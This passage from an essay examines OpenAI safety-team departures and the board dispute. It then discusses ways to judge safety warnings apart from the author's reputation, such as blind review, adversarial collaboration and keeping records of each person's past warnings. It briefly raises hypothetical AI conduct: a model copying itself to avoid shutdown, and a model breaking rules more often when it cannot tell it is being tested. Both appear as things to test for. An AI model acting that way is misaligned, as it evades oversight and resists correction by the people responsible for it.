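Honesty and safety were hard to separate, though. Sutskever said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive" to creating safe AGI. The New Yorker reports that after a board meeting, an employee asked McCauley whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman hadn't mentioned this during many hours of briefing, so the board had no chance to consider the concern.

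This probably concerns the same release that Kokotajlo complained about in June 2024, when he told The New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, and the complaint seemed poorly supported. The later reporting makes it seem much more credible, so anyone who dismissed it as a doomer's rumor was too hasty.

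Sutskever's testimony also gives reason not to take farewell messages literally. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, reports that when Sutskever left in May 2024, he endorsed Altman and the other leaders and expressed confidence that the company would make AGI safe and good for people. That is hard to reconcile with his having spent a year collecting evidence against Altman. Perhaps he had changed his mind or was being polite.

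Rosie Campbell, who worked on the AGI Readiness team, testified that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward products. She worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. When the company disbanded her team, its members could look for other jobs there, but she didn't see one that would let her do the work she wanted. She didn't describe anyone refusing to believe her.

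On May 18, after two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the jurors never reached the allegations and that Musk announced an appeal.

### How unusual the departures were

People often leave AI companies, so the number of safety staff who left OpenAI means little without a comparison. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* (2024) found that 41 of the 702 employees who signed the letter supporting Altman, about 6%, had left by September 2024. Kokotajlo's count implies that OpenAI had lost 14 of its roughly 30 AGI safety staff, or about 47%, by late August.

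The 6% slightly understates OpenAI's departures, since many of the best-known people who left hadn't signed. An informal tally posted online that September, which included people who hadn't signed, found at least 56 departures among the 770 employees, or about 7%. Nineteen of the 56 had belonged to the Superalignment team or worked closely with it. The other 37 were about 5% of the employees outside that group.

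Figures from the investment firm SignalFire, quoted in the forum post *#2 AI Labs*, suggest higher ordinary turnover. According to SignalFire, 67% of OpenAI's hires were still there after two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind and 64% at Meta. OpenAI's rate means losing about 18% of people a year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year, far fewer than the 14 who left in about eight months.

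However, people on a small team don't decide independently whether to leave. They are often friends, and when their leaders quit and the company dissolves the team, the rest have to find new work anyway. So losing 14 of 30 people is less surprising than it would be if they were strangers, and similar groups may follow any popular boss who leaves. Kokotajlo's numbers are also one person's estimate, made four months after he left.

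The board fight seems to have influenced departures separately from safety. Of the 68 employees who hadn't signed when the last version of the letter leaked, at least 19 (28%) later left. Eleven of them had ties to the Superalignment team. The other eight were among at most 57 remaining nonsigners, so at least 14% of nonsigners outside safety left, compared with about 4% of signers outside safety.

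Eight people is a small number, and some of them may have missed the letter because they were on vacation or already preparing to leave, or because the online document for signatures kept crashing. Still, refusing to back Altman seems to have been associated with leaving even among people who had nothing to do with safety. But eight other people connected with the Superalignment team, including Schulman and Sutskever, signed the letter and still left, so the board fight can't explain all the departures.

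OpenAI staff did have attractive offers elsewhere. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI's revolving door risk factor*, describes OpenAI trying to stop staff from leaving for Sutskever's new company while Murati was reportedly recruiting them too. According to SignalFire, engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way. Other AI companies have also had a run of senior exits. Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, lost four cofounders within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

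### Four explanations compared

The departures could reflect discounting by camp, the aftermath of the board fight, a shift of resources to products, or ordinary turnover with good offers elsewhere. Each explains some facts and leaves others unexplained:

| Explanation | Facts it predicts | Facts it doesn't predict |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting by camp | Kokotajlo saw AGI safety staff being marginalized; a lawyer asked Aschenbrenner for his views on AGI | Murati called the chip promise unrealistic rather than unnecessary; Sutskever shared the team's worries and could still win it chips; Brundage thought leaders agreed that no lab was ready for AGI |
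| Aftermath of the board fight | The chip shortage got worse after November 2023; nonsigners left more often, even outside safety; the lawyer asked about loyalty and the board crisis | By one account the shortage began earlier; Kokotajlo had doubts before the crisis; Schulman signed the letter and still left |
| Shift of resources to products | Executives refused the team's requests for chips; OpenAI broke up two teams working on the long term; general research roles fell as a share of job postings | Aschenbrenner got a warning for sending a memo to the board; nonsigners left more often than signers |
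| Ordinary turnover and outside offers | Senior people with no safety role left too; Leike and Schulman joined a competitor | Nearly half of AGI safety staff left, against about 5% of other employees; several leavers protested publicly |

OpenAI's shift to products explains the most about the departures. OODA Loop's *The OpenAI Talent Exodus Gives Rivals an Opening* reports that general research roles fell from 23% of OpenAI's job postings in 2021 to 4.4% in 2024, and quotes a former employee as saying that people who like research "are being forced to do product". Researchers with no view on whether AI could cause extinction would have felt that pressure too. Meyer's article on Brundage adds that staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. A company in a hurry would shorten the tests no matter who asked for more time.

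But OpenAI was growing so fast that it may not have hired fewer researchers, even though their share of job postings fell. The board fight explains why a lawyer would ask about a team's loyalty, which a shift to products doesn't. The Superalignment team probably also lost its best advocate because of that fight.

OpenAI's leaders may still have discounted the safety staff's concerns because of the camp the staff belonged to, though we can't tell from these facts. Leaders who thought the staff were overestimating the danger would have found it easier to give the staff's chips to a product, and might have called the promise unrealistic out of tact. Altman told The New Yorker in 2026 that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff", which suggests some distance from that camp. When the reporters asked to interview researchers working on "existential safety", an OpenAI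 representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Zvi, a frequent critic of the company, points out that "existential safety" isn't a standard term.

An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" answered that the alignment team still existed and was one of the company's largest research programs, with some of the most computing power. He said that when specific teams dissolve, the reason usually has more to do with the people than the work. He is on the alignment team, so he has an interest in defending it but is also in a good position to know. His reply describes 2026, and OpenAI could have changed course since the 2024 departures.

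The explanations can also combine. After November 2023, OpenAI's leaders had a reason to associate worrying about AGI with trying to remove the chief executive, because some of the same people had done both. The leaders might then have distrusted a researcher who worried about AGI but had taken no side. That would be a camp effect, but it would come from doubts about the researcher's loyalty rather than their judgment of the risk. A former employee made a similar distinction in an online discussion of why people leave, writing that untrustworthy leadership had been a significant factor in their decision to quit and that bad safety policies hadn't.

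### Whose testimony the public has heard

Most of the people who have described this period were worried about AGI before they left. They saw things outsiders couldn't, but their view of the company's duty would also make it seem reckless to refuse their requests for chips. A manager who turned down those requests might remember that twenty teams wanted chips and there were only enough for six. Neither Murati nor McGrew replied when Kahn asked for comment, and hardly any other managers have explained those decisions in detail.

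The new jobs of those who left also affect their credibility. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, a competitor that benefits if OpenAI looks careless, and Sutskever founded another competitor. But Leike published his posts before he joined Anthropic, and saying nothing would have been easier for him.

Many others may have had to stay silent. Kahn describes exit agreements that barred departing employees from criticizing OpenAI or even acknowledging that the ban existed. OpenAI told employees they would lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign, and it could take the shares back if they signed and then broke the terms. After the news site Vox revealed this in May 2024, Altman wrote that he hadn't known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and was fixing the paperwork.

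The agreements could distort the record in either direction. They probably silenced some people with serious complaints, which would make the public accounts too mild. But people with moderate doubts about how OpenAI handled warnings had little reason to risk a fortune by discussing them, so those who did speak were likely to be the angriest, and their experience may have been worse than average.

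The largest group missing from this evidence is the people who stayed. Kokotajlo said that friends of his still worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, and that some had moved to teams where they could do similar work. People who stayed could tell us whether managers listened to them, but they had jobs and valuable shares to protect, which is why Kahn's sources stayed anonymous. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reports that Brundage, as he left, urged colleagues to raise concerns inside the company and warned that it wouldn't make the right decisions "if we succumb to groupthink".

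The June 2024 letter was an attempt to address this silence. Its signers said they believed in AI's potential to bring "unprecedented benefits", and listed risks from deeper inequality and misinformation to human extinction. That list includes worries from both camps. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*, OpenAI had by then set up a Safety and Security Committee that included many of its directors. The company also created a hotline for anonymous concerns.

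In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), the journalist Casey Newton predicted that the whistleblowers' letter would be a "Rorschach test" for what readers already thought of the AI safety movement. Readers who feared extinction would see evidence that some insiders were taking the risk seriously, while others would see doomers once again issuing dire warnings without compelling evidence. Newton sympathized with the signers but found their letter vague and the safety argument "a bit tedious". He also accepted that their agreements might have stopped them from saying more.

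Nobody seems to have tested his prediction. A researcher could easily ask people for their p(doom), show them the letter, and ask how convincing they find it. To tell whether people were reacting to the letter's claims or to its signers, the researcher would need to show some of them the same letter signed by people known for thinking extinction risk is overblown.

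## Methods for judging a concern apart from its author's camp

Managers who suspect that an engineer's reputation is affecting their judgment of a safety note can read it without the author's name, ask someone from the other camp to check it, or look up how the author's earlier warnings turned out. Nobody seems to have tested these methods on safety concerns inside an AI company, so the evidence again comes from elsewhere.

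### Hiding the author

Some academic journals remove authors' names before sending papers to reviewers. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested how names affect reviews by having reviewers judge the same finance paper under different names. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with more than 54,000 citations, had written it with his former student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42, according to *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*. The share of reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper was 23% when they saw only Smith's name, 65% when they saw only Inoua's, and 48% when they saw no name.

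Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 points, and Inoua's raised it by 17. More researchers also agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith. A manager with forty unread messages makes a similar choice when deciding which to open based on who sent them.

This was a single paper, and its authors were at opposite extremes of fame, so most names would probably have a smaller effect. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) studied a whole computer science conference. Four committee members reviewed each paper, two who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and from top universities and companies. For famous authors, the odds of a favorable recommendation were more than one and a half times as high.

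Other results are less encouraging. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a study in which hiding names reduced the advantage of prestige less than the researchers had hoped, and reviewers disagreed more. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, reviewers who saw names favored papers with senior coauthors. The lists of top-rated papers with and without names overlapped by only 40%, but this was partly because reviewers' ratings are noisy either way.

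Reviewers who know who wrote a note may agree with one another because they share an opinion of the author, so the greater disagreement when names are hidden isn't necessarily a loss. But it does mean that a manager who hides names should have more than one person read each note.

These experiments all examined status, such as fame, seniority and employer. None varied the author's worldview, which is separate from status. An eminent researcher can be doom-leaning. The reviewers also had no stake in a launch.

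Hiding a name is harder in a small team. *Emerging trends in peer review* notes that the American Economic Association stopped hiding authors' names partly because search engines had made authors too easy to identify. A manager with ten engineers could identify the author without a search engine. If only one of them works on whether models can detect tests, the topic reveals who wrote the note, and a phrase like "instrumental convergence" might too. A colleague could rewrite the note in neutral language, but might drop an important technical detail.

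Another problem is that optional anonymity can reveal an author's camp. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals whose publisher encouraged authors to hide their names but didn't require it. More prestigious authors were less likely to hide theirs. If engineers with good reputations sign their notes and those whom colleagues call doomers don't, the manager will soon assume that unsigned notes come from the second group.

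Anonymity would protect the doom-leaning engineer in the earlier example from an unfair discount, but it would also hide information that the manager could fairly use. Over 1,000 releases, that engineer and the skeptic make 706 objections, 130 of them to flawed releases. A manager who doesn't know who wrote an objection should therefore put the chance of a flaw at about 18%, below the 25% needed to justify a $500,000 delay. If the manager knew the objection came from the skeptic, they would put the chance at 53% and delay the release.

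People who favor showing reviewers the authors' names make a related argument about journals, that famous researchers became famous by doing good work. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* replies that if this fully explained their success in review, their papers would do equally well with the names removed. That reply works when reviewers can judge quality from the paper alone, but it works less well for a forecast about the next model, which depends more on its author's judgment.

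A manager could get some of the benefits of judging a concern both with and without its author's name by estimating the probability that it is valid before seeing the name and again afterward. If the estimate falls from 40% to 20%, the manager can see how much the name mattered and needs to justify the drop. A record of six false alarms this year would be a decent reason, but the author's reputation as a "doomer" would not.

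### Asking someone from the other camp to check

If a colleague who is skeptical of AI risk reads a pessimistic engineer's logs and finds the same problem, their manager can no longer attribute the warning to the engineer's worldview. However, people who disagree so deeply about AI risk might never agree on anything.

The best-known attempt to bring the two sides together gives some support to that worry. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were *superforecasters* (people with excellent records at predicting world events). Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a forum,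 and met in pairs on video calls where each had to summarize the other's view.

At the start of the debate, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public had responded to AI.

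Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the failure. The groups trusted different kinds of evidence. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future and tended to assume that the world changes slowly. People in both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. That is a reasonable way to learn from people whose judgment they trust, but it can also keep members of a camp agreeing with one another.

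Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Both groups still wanted to know it. A demonstration would worry the skeptics in a way that theory hadn't, while years of tests without one would reassure the concerned participants.

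People who disagree about AI risk by the end of the century can therefore still agree that a test is worth running, which is usually all a manager needs. The $2,000 test in the earlier example is worth its cost if a $2 million flaw is more than 0.1% likely. If the doom-leaning engineer puts the chance at 50% and the skeptic puts it at 1%, both should want the test. One participant in the skeptical group wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." The engineer and the skeptic would still disagree about the $500,000 delay, so the check works best for the cheap requests that come first.

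The project was small, and it recruited people because they disagreed. Open Philanthropy, which funded it, also recommended many of the concerned participants. The project took place in 2023, and AI has changed a lot since then. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result from a larger tournament that the institute ran in 2022. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, hardly moved specialists or superforecasters toward each other.

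Events seem to have narrowed the disagreement more than debate did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts the same people made nine months apart about how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where electricity rates 8 and agriculture 9. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap without any organized argument. However, the scale measures how important AI will be, and someone can expect AI to matter as much as agriculture without expecting it to cause deaths.

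In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, people from two opposed schools listed what they agreed on. One side expects AI to transform the world soon after it automates AI research, while the other expects gradual change, as with electricity. Some of these people had spent two days that July looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. Both sides wanted independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and agreed that people should "treat every AI system as possibly misaligned", meaning that its aims may differ from what its developers intended. The skeptical engineer could accept that advice and run the doom-leaning engineer's test without changing their own p(doom).

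Two of the essay's authors, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, later helped lead the study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors rejected what the agents wrote. The team disclosed that some of its leaders are known for thinking runaway superintelligence unlikely, which could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted the results. Many coauthors had different expectations, and some disagreed with the leaders' view that the agents failed because they lacked creativity, thinking instead that the agents had locked themselves into an early idea.

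Kirgis and colleagues published that disagreement along with the reviews, and invited critics to work with them on follow-up studies. They argue that such tests are most persuasive when people with diverse views conduct them. They didn't measure whether readers were more persuaded, but a safety team could easily copy the practice. The two engineers could sign one report and list the points on which they still disagree.

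*Adversarial collaborations*, in which researchers who disagree design a study together, have a better record on narrow questions. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe two camps of psychologists who disagreed about when people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. The two camps designed two experiments together and registered the plans in advance. Their confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results.

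*Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports on 29 scholars who took part in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. The projects took more effort at the start than ordinary collaborations, and the sample left out everyone who had given up partway.

Before running their test, the two engineers should agree on what would count as a problem. They might decide that the model has the flaw if it breaks a rule at least ten percentage points more often when the signs of a test are missing. Without an agreed threshold, the skeptic can call an eight-point gap noise, and the doom-leaning engineer can call it a sign of a much larger problem.

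The main drawback is that the check takes up the checker's time, which is scarce in the week before a launch. A company could also accidentally give the skeptic a veto. If a concern goes forward only when a skeptic endorses it, the company is still discounting concerns because of their author's camp. The skeptic should therefore report what they find in the logs and leave the decision to someone else. When the skeptic offers reassurance, the doom-leaning engineer should check that too.

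### Keeping a record of each person's warnings

In the earlier example, the manager believed that doom-leaning engineers object to 60% of sound releases. If one of them objects to only 10%, the manager will trust that engineer too little because of other people's false alarms. A record of the engineer's objections would let the manager gradually correct this.

One simple way is to start the engineer's record with the camp's average, counted as six false alarms in ten sound releases, and then add the engineer's actual results. The table assumes that one release in ten is flawed and that the engineer objects to 90% of flawed releases.

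| Sound releases the engineer has reviewed | False alarms among them | Estimated false-alarm rate | Chance of a flaw after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 14% |
| 10 | 1 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 22% |
| 30 | 3 | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | 31% |
| 90 | 9 | 15 of 100 (15%) | 40% |

The figure passes the 25% needed for the delay after about 15 sound releases. Starting with ten imaginary releases is a judgment call. If people in the same camp behave very differently, the manager should start with fewer, so that the engineer's own record outweighs them sooner.

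A company with five major releases a year would need more than three years to make fifteen sound ones. In that time it would make only one or two flawed releases, far too few to tell whether the engineer catches 90% of flaws or 50%.

The company should record reassurances as well as warnings, and it shouldn't reduce either to a percentage of correct calls. The skeptic in the example would score 90% and the doom-leaning engineer 45%. But someone who never objected would also score 90%, because 90% of releases are sound. It's better to record how often each person objected to flawed releases and how often they objected to sound ones, as a share of each, with separate figures for each subject.

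Rare harms hardly show up in a colleague's track record. Suppose one engineer thinks each release has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident and another thinks it's 0.1%. Ten releases without an accident would tell their manager almost nothing about who is right, because the chance of such a run is about 90% on the first engineer's estimate and 99% on the second's.

Concerns about distant harms are even harder to judge, because accuracy on near-term questions has done little to show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had been settled by 2025. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk a person saw. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%,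 to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did, in July 2025. Experts did better on the AI benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions.

Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A skeptic's record will benefit in the same way during any quiet period, whether or not the skeptic understands the danger.

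There is another reason why skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to the long term. Karger and colleagues found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are less likely to embarrass them. So the doom-leaning engineer could have an excellent record of predicting test results a month ahead and still overestimate the chance of catastrophe by 2100. That overestimate would be no reason to doubt their next warning about a test.

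When no outcome is available yet, a record of how someone's forecasts have changed may help in judging their concern. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a post from April 2026, tracks named forecasters and notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their AGI forecasts to later dates during 2025 and then to earlier dates in 2026. Someone who revises in both directions is responding to something, though not necessarily correctly.

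Averted harms cause the most unfair entries in a record of an engineer's past warnings. If an engineer warns of a flaw and the company fixes it, a careless manager might remember a false alarm because nothing went wrong. The record should therefore show what an investigation found, rather than whether harm followed. A warning that nobody investigated should stay marked as unresolved. Otherwise, a manager who ignores doom-leaning engineers would fill their records with apparent false alarms and then cite those records as the reason for ignoring them.

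Keeping a record of people's warnings can also make them afraid to speak up, since the easiest way to avoid a false alarm is to say nothing. Asking for probabilities reduces this pressure. If an engineer gives each of ten releases a 30% chance of a flaw and three turn out to be flawed, the estimates were accurate, even though the other seven releases had no flaw.

### Testing for discounting by camp directly

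A company could test whether its managers discount concerns because of the author's camp by running the experiment with identical memos proposed earlier. Each memo would carry one of three randomly assigned author profiles, differing only in whether the author is described as doom-leaning, skeptical or of unknown views. Managers would estimate the probability of the flaw, rate how serious it would be, and divide a fixed number of hours of follow-up testing among several concerns. Some memos should contain a result that a colleague could check and others a forecast, so that the company can see whether camp matters more for forecasts.

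The first practical obstacle is sample size. If managers' estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an experiment needs about 100 managers for each of the three versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap between any two. Few AI companies could spare 300 managers. If each manager instead read twelve different notes, four from each kind of author, 50 managers would supply 200 ratings per version, and researchers could compare ratings from the same manager. But by the twelfth note, many managers would have guessed what the study was about and started answering more carefully.

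The authors in this version have to be fictional, because putting a real engineer's name on a warning they never wrote could damage their reputation and might delay a real launch. Managers should know from the start that they are in a study and that the notes are invented, and should learn afterwards why the authors varied. Telling them this makes the study less realistic, since no manager will lose a bonus by granting testing hours to a fictional colleague.

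A second version could use real concerns without deceiving anyone. As at the conference that Tomkins and colleagues studied, four reviewers would read each concern, two with the author's name and two without. Suppose reviewers who don't see names give an average estimate of 40% for concerns from both camps, while those who do give 30% for doom-leaning authors and 45% for skeptical ones. Seeing names would then have lowered the estimates for doom-leaning authors by ten points and raised those for skeptics by five. However, reviewers also learn about an author's rank, record and manners from a real name, so some of that 15-point difference might have nothing to do with camp. The fictional version can separate the effect of camp from the effects of these other traits.

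Only the version with real authors could show whether the discount is a mistake. Once the company had investigated the concerns, researchers could check whether the estimates made with names were closer to the truth than those made without. In the fictional version, researchers assign authors to notes at random, so the label gives no information about the flaw, and even a sensible discount would look like an error.

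*Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* explains why such experiments are rare even in science. Experiments on people face ethical limits, journals normally forbid submitting a paper to two places at once, and decisions about real papers affect careers. A company, unlike a journal author, can show the same note to several reviewers. But decisions about real safety concerns affect far more than careers, so every concern should also go through the normal process without delay, with the author's name attached, whatever the study's reviewers think of it.

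Someone would also have to sort real employees into camps. Asking colleagues how they see one another would produce a list of suspected doomers, which could harm the people on it if managers saw it when deciding promotions. An outside university team could hold the list, let people decline to take part, and publish only averages for groups large enough that no individual could be identified.

The company's lawyers might still object, because a finding that managers had ignored good warnings could end up in court. The outside team should therefore get the right to publish before collecting any data. It should also include people from both camps who agree in advance on how large a gap would count as discounting.
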